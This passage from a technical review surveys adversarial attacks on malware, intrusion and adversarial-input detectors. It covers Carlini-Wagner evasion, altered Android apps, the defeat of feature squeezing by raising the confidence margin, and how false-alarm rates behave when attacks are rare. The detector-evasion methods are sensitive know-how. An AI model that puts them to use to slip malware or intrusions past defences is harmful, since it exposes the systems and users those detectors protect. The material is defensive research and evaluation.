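Chen and colleagues define the evasion rate as the share of all malware in the test set that the detector labels benign. This is the false negative rate after the attack, so it includes malware that the detector had already missed. When the attacker knew only the features, 14% of the malware evaded the three-nearest-neighbour classifier, but 11% had evaded it before the attack.

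As in the earlier attacks on malicious inputs alone, the FPR cannot change. The effect on accuracy therefore depends only on the FNR and the share of malware, π:

accuracy before − accuracy after = π × (FNR after − FNR before)

The FPR cancels out, so it does not matter that Chen and colleagues do not report it. For the random forest, the formula gives the following accuracy losses in percentage points.

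| CW attack | Rise in FNR | Loss if half the apps are malware | Loss if a tenth are malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| App's own code, κ = 0 | 18 | 9 | 1.8 |
| App's own code, κ = 100 | 55 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| Any family, most knowledge | 95 | 47.5 | 9.5 |

Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, examined ten detectors, including MaMaDroid and Drebin, and concluded that the detectors' published results were too optimistic. Two of the five causes were an unrealistic ratio of malware to benign apps and a failure to account for how apps change over time. In Chen and colleagues' data the malware dates from 2010 to 2012 and the benign apps from 2014, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell old apps from newer ones.

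In a side test, Chen and colleagues applied their attack to benign apps, and MaMaDroid or Drebin (they do not specify which) flagged about 20% of them as malware. They take this as a sign that the attack has little effect on benign apps, but they do not report the FPR on the same apps before the change, and MaMaDroid's may already have been about that high. They report an F1 of 0.88 for the version of MaMaDroid with 11 families. If that F1 is for the random forest, which caught 96% of malware, precision was about 81%. On a nearly equal mix of malicious and benign apps, this implies an FPR of about 21% before any attack.

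### What a realisable attack requires

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out a general theory of attacks on real objects. They call the set of possible apps the problem space and the set of possible feature vectors the feature space. Feature extraction, written φ, turns an app z into a vector x = φ(z). It usually has no inverse, so an attacker who knows which features would fool the detector still has to find a program that has them. A change to the app must also meet four conditions:

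- The attacker has the means to make it, for example by adding code where removing code is too risky.
- The program still behaves as before, according to a chosen set of tests.
- The result looks genuine to someone who inspects it.
- The change survives routine clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these conditions often changes other features too. If δ is the intended change and η the side effects, the detector receives x + δ + η. Suppose a linear detector flags any app that scores above zero, and a malicious app scores 0.5. Adding one feature with a weight of −0.8 would lower the score to −0.3 and evade detection. But if the code for this feature brings in two others, each with a weight of 0.3, the score ends at 0.3 and the app is still detected. With the same side effects, an attack that aimed for −0.7 in the feature space would end at −0.1 and evade detection.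 A confidence margin can therefore help with real programs as well as with transfer.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. The reverse holds only if the attacker can also produce every permitted change to the features, as with the pixels of an image. A thorough feature-space test therefore gives an upper limit on the FNR that real altered apps could cause, if the test's constraints are no stricter than the real ones.

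They then used a collection of about 170,000 real apps, a tenth of them malware, to attack Drebin and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Every app that their software could process without an error evaded both detectors, usually in less than two minutes. Sec-SVM required more altered features, but the size and structure of the altered apps hardly differed between the two detectors. Counting altered features had therefore made the defence look stronger than it was. Sec-SVM also missed more malware before the attack, 31% of the malware in the test set compared with 10% for Drebin.

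### Do feature-space results overstate the danger?

The theory supports an objection to many published attacks: a feature vector that fools a detector harms nobody if no working app has those features. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) extend the objection to attacks that do produce apps. They reviewed ten, including those of Chen and Pierazzi and their colleagues, and found that many break the app or were never properly tested. Most researchers had checked, at most, that an altered app could be installed and started. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can start normally after its harmful part has stopped working.

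The false negative rate (FNR) includes altered apps that evade detection even if they no longer work. If 99% of altered apps evade detection but half of those no longer do any harm, only about 50% of the altered apps are working malware that the detector missed. Chen and colleagues confirmed that their altered apps started, but only presumed that the original functions had survived. Scano and colleagues think these changes probably preserve an app's behaviour, but expect the changes to work poorly against detectors that use other kinds of features. They could not check the method because its code is not public.

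Scano and colleagues also present their own attack. They ran each app before and after the change on a physical phone and compared its behaviour, which is a much stricter test than checking that it starts. The altered apps still evaded four detectors at high rates and roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Researchers who propose a new attack have an interest in finding fault with earlier ones, but this result is evidence against the idea that the danger is only theoretical.

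A competition at the 2025 SaTML conference on machine learning security tested detectors both ways. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the results and their winning entry, which passes an app through a sequence of differently trained neural networks. The competition admitted only detectors with an FPR of at most 1% on 5,000 benign apps, then measured how many of 1,250 malicious apps they detected. It did not use the CW attack. The table gives error rates calculated from the published detection rates.

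| Detector | FPR | FNR, no attack | FNR, 25 features changed | FNR, 100 features changed | FNR, real apps altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.4% | 22.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.4% | 24.6% | 85.0% | 94.6% | 88.3% |
| C-PCT | 0.4% | 40.4% | 95.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% |
| DeepTrust | 1.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% | 80.1% | 22.3% |

The feature-space test predicted the results with real apps well for Drebin, but it greatly overstated the threat to DeepTrust, at least from this particular attack. The need to keep the app working may explain the gap, but so may the attackers' knowledge. In the feature-space test the attacker knew the features and could see the detector's confidence scores, while the attacker who altered real apps knew neither the model nor its features. A better-informed attacker might have raised DeepTrust's 22.3% considerably. That figure comes from DeepTrust's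 designers, because DeepTrust was not an official entrant in the test with real apps.

The limit on FPR kept the comparison fair. One of DeepTrust's component networks caught 47.0% of the malware with 25 changed features, compared with 43.3% for the full system, but its FPR of 1.7% would have been too high to qualify.

### Making evasion harder

DeepTrust's networks get much of their resistance from adversarial training, which *REPLICANT* (2026) describes as one of the few defences with consistent results in experiments. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) seeks a guarantee instead. It proves that any robust detector can be broken down into a feature mapping followed by a monotonic detector, whose malware score never falls when a feature rises. An attacker who can only raise features therefore cannot lower the score. However, signs that an app is legitimate cannot lower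 it either, which may make false alarms harder to avoid.

Nasr and colleagues, several of them at Google, tested a defence in Gmail's malware scanner. Gmail uses a neural network to identify each attachment's file type and send it to a specialised scanner, so misidentified malware can go to a scanner that does not recognise it. The researchers, who had full knowledge of the network because its parameters were public, fooled it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. After they added a defence, which Gmail now uses, changing 50 bytes worked in only 20% of cases. Some of this improvement may come from the attacker knowing less, because the researchers assumed, when testing defences, that Google keeps certain details secret. Both percentages measure how often the file-type network was fooled, not the FNR of Gmail's malware detection as a whole.

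## Detectors built to spot Carlini-Wagner inputs

A defender can add a second classifier that looks for altered inputs and rejects them, instead of making the original classifier harder to fool. In tests where the attacker did not know about the detector, such detectors have caught more than 99% of CW examples. Attackers who knew about the detector have evaded most of the ones they tried, often with only a slightly larger perturbation.

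### What counts as an error

For these detectors, "positive" means "attacked". A false positive is an unaltered input, such as an ordinary photograph, that the detector rejects. A false negative is an attacked input that the detector passes to the main classifier, which will probably misclassify it. If the main classifier labels an unaltered photograph of a cat as a dog, that does not count as a detector error, because the input is still negative.

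Every altered input is positive, so an attacker can raise only the FNR.

Some altered inputs fail to fool the main classifier. *Feature Squeezing* reports these separately and calculates its detection rates from the inputs that do fool it, because a failed input does no direct harm if the detector misses it.

### How feature squeezing works

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, tested a simple detector against all three versions of the CW attack. The detector, called feature squeezing, makes a simplified copy of an image, runs the classifier on both the original and the copy, and flags the image if the two outputs differ too much.

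One way to simplify an image is to reduce its colour depth. With one bit per pixel, every value below 0.5 becomes black and the rest become white, so a pixel at 0.1 can rise by 0.3 without changing the simplified image. Another is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If a window contains the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the median is 0.1, so the 0.9 disappears. Colour reduction works best against small changes to many pixels, while median smoothing works best against large changes to a few.

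The detector's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, so the score lies between 0 and 2. The following example has three classes.

| Image | Probabilities, original | Probabilities, simplified | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Attacked | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 1.60 |

A threshold anywhere between 0.06 and 1.60 would separate these two images.

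Xu and colleagues suggest that the CW attack is easy to detect this way because it changes each image so little. An example that barely crosses the decision boundary can fall back across it after light smoothing. The MNIST network misclassified every untargeted L2 example but classified 90% of them correctly after smoothing. The figure was 68% on CIFAR-10.

### Detection rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

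Xu and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset in six ways, using each of the three versions of the attack with and without a target class. They added 6,000 unaltered images and used half of the combined set to find the threshold with the highest accuracy. A detector based on median smoothing had these results on the other half.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.80% | 87.50% |
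| True positive rate | 99.33% | 95.27% |
| FNR | 0.67% | 4.73% |
| FPR | 1.73% | 20.27% |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.871 |

The attacker in this test knew everything about the main classifier but did not adapt to the detector.

The datasets differ most in FPR, with the detector rejecting one in five unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the main classifier, which was only 78.3% accurate on the unaltered images they checked. Its predictions for many unaltered images were unstable, so smoothing could change them as much as it changed the predictions for attacked images.

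Later results support this explanation. In *Feature Squeezing*, the same three researchers used a CIFAR-10 network with about 95% accuracy. The same type of smoothing, with the threshold set for an FPR of at most 5%, caught 98% to 100% of successful targeted CW examples. The researchers also changed the attack settings and how they chose the threshold, so the better network may not explain the whole improvement.

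The best combined detector for CIFAR-10 caught at least 98% of the CW examples but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, a much cruder attack. The researchers suspect the gap arises because simplifying an image removes small perturbations better than large ones.

### When attacked inputs are rare

Half of the images in the 2017 test were attacked. In practice, attacks may be much rarer, which greatly changes the share of alarms that are justified. If π is the share of attacked inputs, then

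false alarms per true alarm = (1 − π) × FPR / (π × true positive rate)

With one attacked input in 1,000, the MNIST detector raises 999 × 0.0173 ≈ 17.3 false alarms for every 0.99 true ones.

| Share of inputs attacked | MNIST: false alarms per true alarm | MNIST: precision | CIFAR-10: false alarms per true alarm | CIFAR-10: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02 | 98.3% | 0.2 | 82.5% |
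| 1 in 100 | 1.7 | 36.7% | 21 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 | 5.4% | 213 | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks. *Feature Squeezing* reports results at two thresholds for each dataset, using a mix of attacks that includes CW. The last column assumes that one input in 1,000 is an attack.

| Data | FPR | Successful attacks missed | False alarms per true alarm |
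|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.98% | 1.9% | 41 |
| MNIST | 0.40% | 21.3% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93% | 15.5% | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 38.1% | 21 |

Even after a tenfold cut in its false positive rate on MNIST, the detector would raise five false alarms for every true one and miss about a fifth of successful attacks.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, using the L2 version of their attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detectors fall into four groups:

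- Three use a neural network trained to recognise attacked inputs.
- Three use principal component analysis, which describes data as a weighted sum of standard patterns, to look for unusual weights or to discard some of the patterns.
- Two use other statistical tests to compare inputs with honest data.
- Two blur the image or randomly switch off parts of the network, to see whether the answer changes.

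They considered three kinds of attacker: one who did not know there was a detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it worked but not its parameters. The table gives results for five of the detectors. Its last column compares the average L2 distance needed to fool the classifier alone with the distance needed to also evade the detector.

| Detector | Data | Unaware attacker: share detected | Aware attacker | Distance without / with detector |
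|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "attacked" class | MNIST | 98.5% | always succeeds | 2.05 / 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 98% | always succeeds | 2.05 / 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with an FPR of 28% | evades detection | 0.169 / 0.227 |
| Statistical test on the last hidden layer | MNIST | effective | evades detection | 2.05 / 3.81 |
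| Randomly switched-off neurons | MNIST | 75% | succeeds 98% of the time | 2.05 / 3.68 |

For the extra-class detector, the FNR rose from 1.5% to 100%.

Several detectors failed even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Tests on simpler attacks had made two of them look much better than they were. The one that uses the outputs of the classifier's inner layers had caught 99% of examples from simpler attacks, but it caught only 81% of CW examples and wrongly rejected 28% of clean images. The other, which applies principal component analysis to the inner layers, caught 62% of CW examples on MNIST and wrongly rejected 37% of clean images.

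Some detectors relied on the pixels at the edge of MNIST images, which are almost always black and which existing attacks often changed. One detector based on principal components in effect detected these changes. It found no difference between unmodified and attacked images on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. The test on the last hidden layer also worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where it rated the attacked image as more normal than the original 80% of the time.

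Hiding the detector's parameters gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner used different data to train their own copy of the detector that reads inner layers. Of the examples that fooled the copy, 84% also fooled the original, and this rose to 98% with a higher confidence margin.

A detection rate measured against an unaware attacker is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will do against an aware one. Even the ranking of two detectors can reverse. The extra-class detector caught 98.5% of examples from an unaware attacker, but an aware one needed only 10% more distance to evade it. Randomly switching off neurons caught only 75%, but evading it took about 80% more distance. (The comparison is rough because the 75% refers to high-confidence examples.) The retraining test by Roshan and colleagues, described earlier, is also a poor guide to performance against an aware attacker.

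Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers attack their own detectors with full knowledge of how they work, and report how much an input must be changed to evade them. They also ask for the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, because accuracy can hide large differences between detectors. On a balanced test set, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms is 60% accurate, the same as one that catches every attack but rejects 80% of unaltered inputs.

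### Later attacks on feature squeezing

The ten-detector study did not include feature squeezing, but two other groups soon tested it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked a version that combines colour reduction with smoothing. They drew 100 images from each dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. An attacker who knew about the detector evaded it on all of the remaining images.

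| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L2 distance, no defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing alone hardly increased the distance, even though it worked well against unaware attackers. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had a lower average score than clean images (0.168 versus 0.225), so a different threshold would not have helped much.

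He and colleagues also combined three detectors from the ten-detector study and rejected any image that at least one of them flagged. An attacker who knew about the detectors still succeeded, though the average distance rose from 0.11 to 0.18. Examples that fooled one detector often fooled another, which may explain why combining them added so little. Combining detectors this way can also increase the FPR, because each one adds its own false alarms.

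Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, only raised the confidence margin κ of the standard CW attack above 10, the value used in the original tests. They did not tailor the attack to the detector. The table shows results for untargeted attacks on 100 images from each dataset.

| Data | κ | Attack success against the detector | Mean L2 distance |
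|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

This is what we would expect if feature squeezing works by pushing examples back across a nearby boundary, since examples further past the boundary would survive. A detection rate therefore means little without the value of κ, even when the attacker is unaware of the detector.

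### Does detection still raise the attacker's cost?

*Feature Squeezing* acknowledges that an attacker can adapt to the detector, but argues that adapting takes much more computation. It tests the attack by He and colleagues against a stricter MNIST detector, with a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076, and a different main classifier. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted as success, 44% with one choice of target class and 24% with the least likely class as the target. It took about 20 seconds per image, about 60 times as long as the ordinary L2 attack, and many of the resulting images were obviously altered.

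When the designers limited each pixel's change to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less. This figure probably overstates the protection, because they appear to have trimmed finished examples to fit the limit. An attack that took the limit into account from the start might succeed more often.

They also tried making the detector unpredictable by randomly varying the brightness cut-off between black and white pixels. The attack's success rate without a target class fell from 68% to 17%, but rose to about 47% when the attacker prepared for several possible cut-offs. The perturbations became even larger.

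The argument that detectors make attacks harder is stronger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner note that on MNIST a distance of 3.81 begins to be visible to people. On CIFAR-10, attackers can often double or triple the distance without anyone noticing. Twenty seconds of computing is also a short time for someone who needs only one image to get through.

Detection can also hinder an attacker who has to experiment on a live system. On MNIST, the feature-squeezing detector flagged 20% of altered images that failed to fool the classifier. If the flags were independent, someone who submitted ten failed attempts would have an 89% chance of triggering at least one alarm, and the operator could then block the account. But at the detector's FPR of 3.98%, an honest user who submitted ten images would also have a 33% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

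Detectors that monitor a series of queries are designed for this situation. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack evaded its detector only by adding so much noise that it defeated the purpose of the attack. Such detectors offer less protection against a white-box CW attack, because an attacker with a copy of the model can create the image offline and submit only the finished version.

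### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a system that can reject inputs, and is robust up to a distance ε, can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is robust up to ε/2. The difference in difficulty between detecting altered inputs and classifying them correctly is therefore smaller than it seemed to researchers, who turned to detection partly because they thought it was easier.

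Suppose the system classifies an unaltered image x correctly, and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version within ε of x. An attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x′. If the system rejects x′, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of x′ for any image that the system accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct.

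The search would take far too long in practice, but researchers can use the proof to check claims about detectors. If a detector's designers claim 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, they imply that a classifier could reach 90% at 4/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79% without extra training data. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known.

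This does not prove that the 12 claims are false, since a classifier with unlimited computing time might be that robust. Tramèr considers this unlikely because the evidence suggests that the amount of training data limits robustness, and his construction needs no more data than the original detector. Later attacks had also completely broken many of the 12 detectors.

### Detectors in 2026

Several recent papers include attacks on the detector itself. *Learning to Verify* (2026) compares detectors by attacking each one through its own anomaly score, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images. Its own detector did best on all three datasets. Against a CW-style L2 attack, it caught more examples on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, than on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. *USAD* (2026), which presents a statistical detector, likewise gives the attacker full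 access to the classifier and the detector.

Other researchers try to detect attacks that their detectors were not trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD examples and reports that it separates CW examples well from unmodified images. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses neither the main classifier nor any knowledge of the attack. It compares each image with a few fixed captions in CLIP, a model that links images and text. Tests on unseen attacks address an important weakness, but they don't measure how well a detector handles attacks designed to evade it. The first paper also tests its detector separately against an attacker who knows about it.

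Retraining a detector on new attacks can also make it flag more harmless inputs. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which concerns malicious instructions on web pages rather than CW, retraining stopped every attack but raised the false alarm rate from 1.1% to 38.9% for one AI agent and 76.7% for another.

Even at the lower false positive rates now in use, false alarms can far outnumber true ones when attacks are rare. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a false positive rate of 2% and tests on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, a detector with that rate would raise about 20 false alarms for each true one, even if it never missed an attack. At the 5% rate used in *Learning to Verify*, it would raise about 50.

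## What a change in each error rate means for security

Missed attacks and false alarms do different kinds of harm. An intruder the detector misses can steal data or move to other machines while nobody is looking for them. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time and, if the system responds automatically, may also cut off an honest user. UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a detector, and then real attacks go unseen.

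### Which error moved in each case

Image networks have no class that raises an alarm, so this comparison covers only the detectors.

| Detector | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Four car-network detectors (FGSM) | rose markedly for three | no significant change |
| Network classifier, CICIDS-2017 | rose to about 70%, or stayed near 3% | stayed near 3%, or rose to about 70% |
| Kitsune | probably 100% of the attacked inputs near the threshold | 100% of the attacked benign inputs |
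| MaMaDroid with a random forest | rose from 4% to between 22% and 99% | could not change |
| Detector of CW inputs with an "attacked" class | rose from 1.5% to 100% | could not change |

The table shows mostly missed attacks, partly because most researchers altered only malicious inputs. Real attackers usually face the same limit, since they control their own traffic and malware but not other people's. To cause false alarms, they have to send harmless traffic that looks malicious. Against Kitsune, this was probably easier than preventing alarms on malicious traffic.

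### One day at a network detector

Suppose a detector with an FPR of 0.1% and an FNR of 5% checks 1,000,000 events a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. On one day, an attacker disguises malicious events and raises the FNR to 70%. On another, an attacker crafts 10,000 of the benign events so that they all raise alarms.

| | Ordinary day | Disguised attacks | Crafted false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
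| True alarms | 950 | 300 | 950 |
| Missed attacks | 50 | 700 | 50 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 | 10,989 |
| FNR | 5% | 70% | 5% |
| FPR | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Accuracy | 99.895% | 99.830% | 98.896% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 48.7% | 23.1% | 8.0% |
| F1 | 64.4% | 26.1% | 14.7% |

When the attacker disguises malicious events, the detector misses 14 times as many of them, but its accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The number of alarms drops from 1,949 to 1,299, so the operator might think there was less malicious activity than usual.

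The crafted false alarms leave the FNR at 5%, but they can still hide intrusions. If the analysts have time to check only 1,949 alarms, their usual number, and pick them at random, they will find about 155 of the 950 real ones. The remaining 795 or so, plus the 50 intrusions that the detector missed, make about 845 that go unnoticed, more than on the day with an FNR of 70%. This estimate is pessimistic, because analysts can group similar alarms, and 10,000 crafted events may well resemble each other.

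If the system blocks the sender after every alarm, false alarms block legitimate senders without any analyst being involved. An attacker who can make traffic appear to come from a customer or a partner company could deliberately trigger alarms to get them blocked.

It is unclear which of the CICIDS-2017 classifier's two error rates under the CW attack, about 70% and 3%, is the FNR and which is the FPR. If the FNR were 70% and the FPR 3% across all of the same day's events, the classifier would miss 700 attacks and raise about 30,000 false alarms, and its accuracy would be 96.9%. If the rates were the other way round, it would miss only 30 attacks but raise about 699,000 false alarms, and its accuracy would be 30.1%.

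### Why rare attacks make false alarms so costly

Intrusion detectors have the same problem as detectors of CW inputs. Because attacks are rare, about half the alarms are false even on the ordinary day. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they overlook this rarity and assume that an alarm from an accurate detector is probably right.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked through the problem for a small computer installation with a few dozen users. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. So only 20 records in a million are malicious, a share 50 times smaller than in the example above.

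| Share of malicious records detected | FPR | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | about 66% |
| 70% | 0.001% | about 58% |
| 100% | 0.1% | about 2% |

Missing 30% of the malicious records barely changes how much an operator can trust an alarm, but a hundredfold increase in the FPR makes the alarms almost useless. Axelsson therefore considered the false alarm rate the main limit on a detector's usefulness. He recommends judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not against the number of false alarms that could have occurred. Beznosov (2012) quotes this recommendation to students in *Intrusion Detection*.

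Axelsson could find no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, steel mills and large ships. It suggested that most people would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He also mentions old advice that burglars should try to get around an alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and will react less. An attacker can create the same conditions on purpose by making a detector raise many false alarms.

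The fallacy also applies to events that raise no alarm. On the ordinary day, about 0.005% of them are malicious, compared with 0.07% after the attacker disguises malicious events. Almost all of them are benign in both cases, so an operator who spot-checks a few hundred will probably not notice that most attacks now get through.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which responding to every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

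### Missed attacks and false alarms in a car's network

Few researchers measure both error rates under attack. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Nirab Hossain and Pablo Moriano do so for detectors on the Controller Area Network (CAN), which connects a car's electronic components. They used ROAD, a public collection of traffic recorded from a real car on a test stand. Their selection contains about 1.5 million benign messages and 49,663 malicious ones, such as those that report a false speed or switch on the reversing light.

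Hossain and Moriano trained a decision tree, three models that combine many trees (random forest, extra trees and XGBoost) and a small neural network. Each model classifies a message by its eight data bytes alone. The attacks could change each byte, a number from 0 to 255, by at most 1 or at most 5. They used FGSM, PGD and the iterative gradient sign method, which they call BIM, but not CW. They generated all the altered messages using the neural network, then tried them on the other models.

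The table gives the results for the "reversing light on" attack under PGD with changes of up to 5. The rates before the attack are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Missed before | Missed after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.8% | 95.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Random forest | 1.7% | 92.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Extra trees | 1.8% | 50.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
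| XGBoost | 2.1% | 93.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Neural network | 11.0% | 45.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The attack hid malicious messages far more easily than it caused false alarms, the opposite of the pattern in Kitsune. Across all the scenarios, no attack made a model flag more than 1.8% of the altered benign messages. But benign messages are so common that even small increases in that share matter. Before the attack, the decision tree raised 14,922 true alarms and 1,737 false ones in this scenario. Afterwards, it raised 762 true alarms and 4,497 false ones.

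Hossain and Moriano conclude that extra trees offers the best balance, with missed-attack rates generally below 60%. But in their "reversing light off" scenario, extra trees missed 99.7% of the malicious messages under the same PGD attack, compared with 85.6% for the neural network. They also report that the neural network failed completely in the scenario with false engine temperatures, but that result is based on six altered messages, and the network had missed all 88 malicious messages in this scenario before any attack.

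The attacks may have been weak. In the "reversing light on" scenario, FGSM and BIM left the decision tree's missed attacks at exactly 273, whether bytes could change by 1 or by 5. If the neural network's gradients were close to zero, FGSM and BIM would hardly have changed the messages, and much of PGD's damage would have come from its random start. Hossain and Moriano do not test this explanation. They acknowledge that the altered messages may not keep their original meaning, so some of the "missed attacks" might no longer affect the car.

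### What a lower F1 says about false alarms

If two attacks on the same test set produce the same FNR, the numbers of detected and missed attacks are also the same. F1 can then differ only if the number of false alarms differs, so the attack with the lower F1 must have caused more of them. For example, FNR is 5% on both the ordinary day and the day with crafted false alarms, but F1 falls from 64.4% to 14.7%.

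A recent comparison of attacks seems to be an example of this. In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. They used universal perturbations, in which the attacker computes one change in advance, here from about 600 flows, and adds it to every flow. At an L2 limit of 0.09, their attack and an older one both produced an FNR of 72%, but theirs produced a lower F1.

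By the rule above, their attack caused more false alarms, but the difference can only be small, because FNR and accuracy (73%) were the same under both attacks after rounding. If both were exactly equal, the number of false alarms would be equal too.

The published figures are also averages over 150 runs, and averaging can lower F1 even when false alarms don't increase. Suppose neither attack causes any false alarms. If one attack leaves the detector with a recall of 28% in every run, the average F1 is 43.8%. If the other leaves it with a recall of 0% in half the runs and 56% in the rest, the average recall is still 28%, but the average F1 is only 35.9%. The rule is therefore reliable for a single run, but for averages the researchers would need to publish the false alarm figures.

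The older attack comes from the same group. In tests that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, it raised the FNR to about 90% and lowered accuracy to about 65%. Malicious flows made up 38% of the test set, so missing 90% of them would by itself lower accuracy to about 66%. Nearly all the lost accuracy therefore came from missed malicious flows.

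The 2025 experiments also tested attacks under realistic limits. The attacker could directly change only five features, such as a flow's duration and number of packets, and the researchers recalculated eight others to match. Under these limits, BIM lost more than half its effect.

### Why a test result is not a forecast

An FNR of 70% in a test does not mean that 70% of next month's intrusions will succeed. Similarly, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how the standard measure of robustness, the share of altered test inputs that a model still classifies correctly, applies to systems in actual use.

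One reason is that a test usually alters every malicious input, while a real attacker may alter only some. If someone disguises 100 of the day's 1,000 malicious events and 70 get through, the detector misses those 70 and about 45 of the other 900, so the FNR for the whole day is about 11.5%.

Attackers can also choose the kind of attack that works best. Under the stronger PGD attack in the car study, the extra trees classifier missed none of the messages that flood the network with random data, 19% of those that report a false speed, and 99.7% of those that switch the reversing light off. An average over these scenarios would understate the risk from an attacker who only wanted to switch off the light.

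Repeated attempts help an attacker who needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of evading detection, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. But the failed attempts raise alarms, and the operator may block the attacker before the twentieth.

An intrusion may consist of many events. In Axelsson's example, each intrusion consists of ten log records. If the detector has a 70% chance of missing each record, and the misses are independent, it misses all ten only 2.8% of the time. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that works on one record will often work on similar ones.

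Other defences reduce the damage further. If a second system catches 80% of what the first one misses, the 700 missed attacks fall to 140. But if both systems rely on the same features, the same change to an input may fool both.

Finally, the attacker may not be able to see the model's parameters. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that researchers have reported success rates above 95% in this setting with fewer than 1,000 queries to an image classifier. It finds such attacks less effective against commercial cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

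### How real attackers evade classifiers

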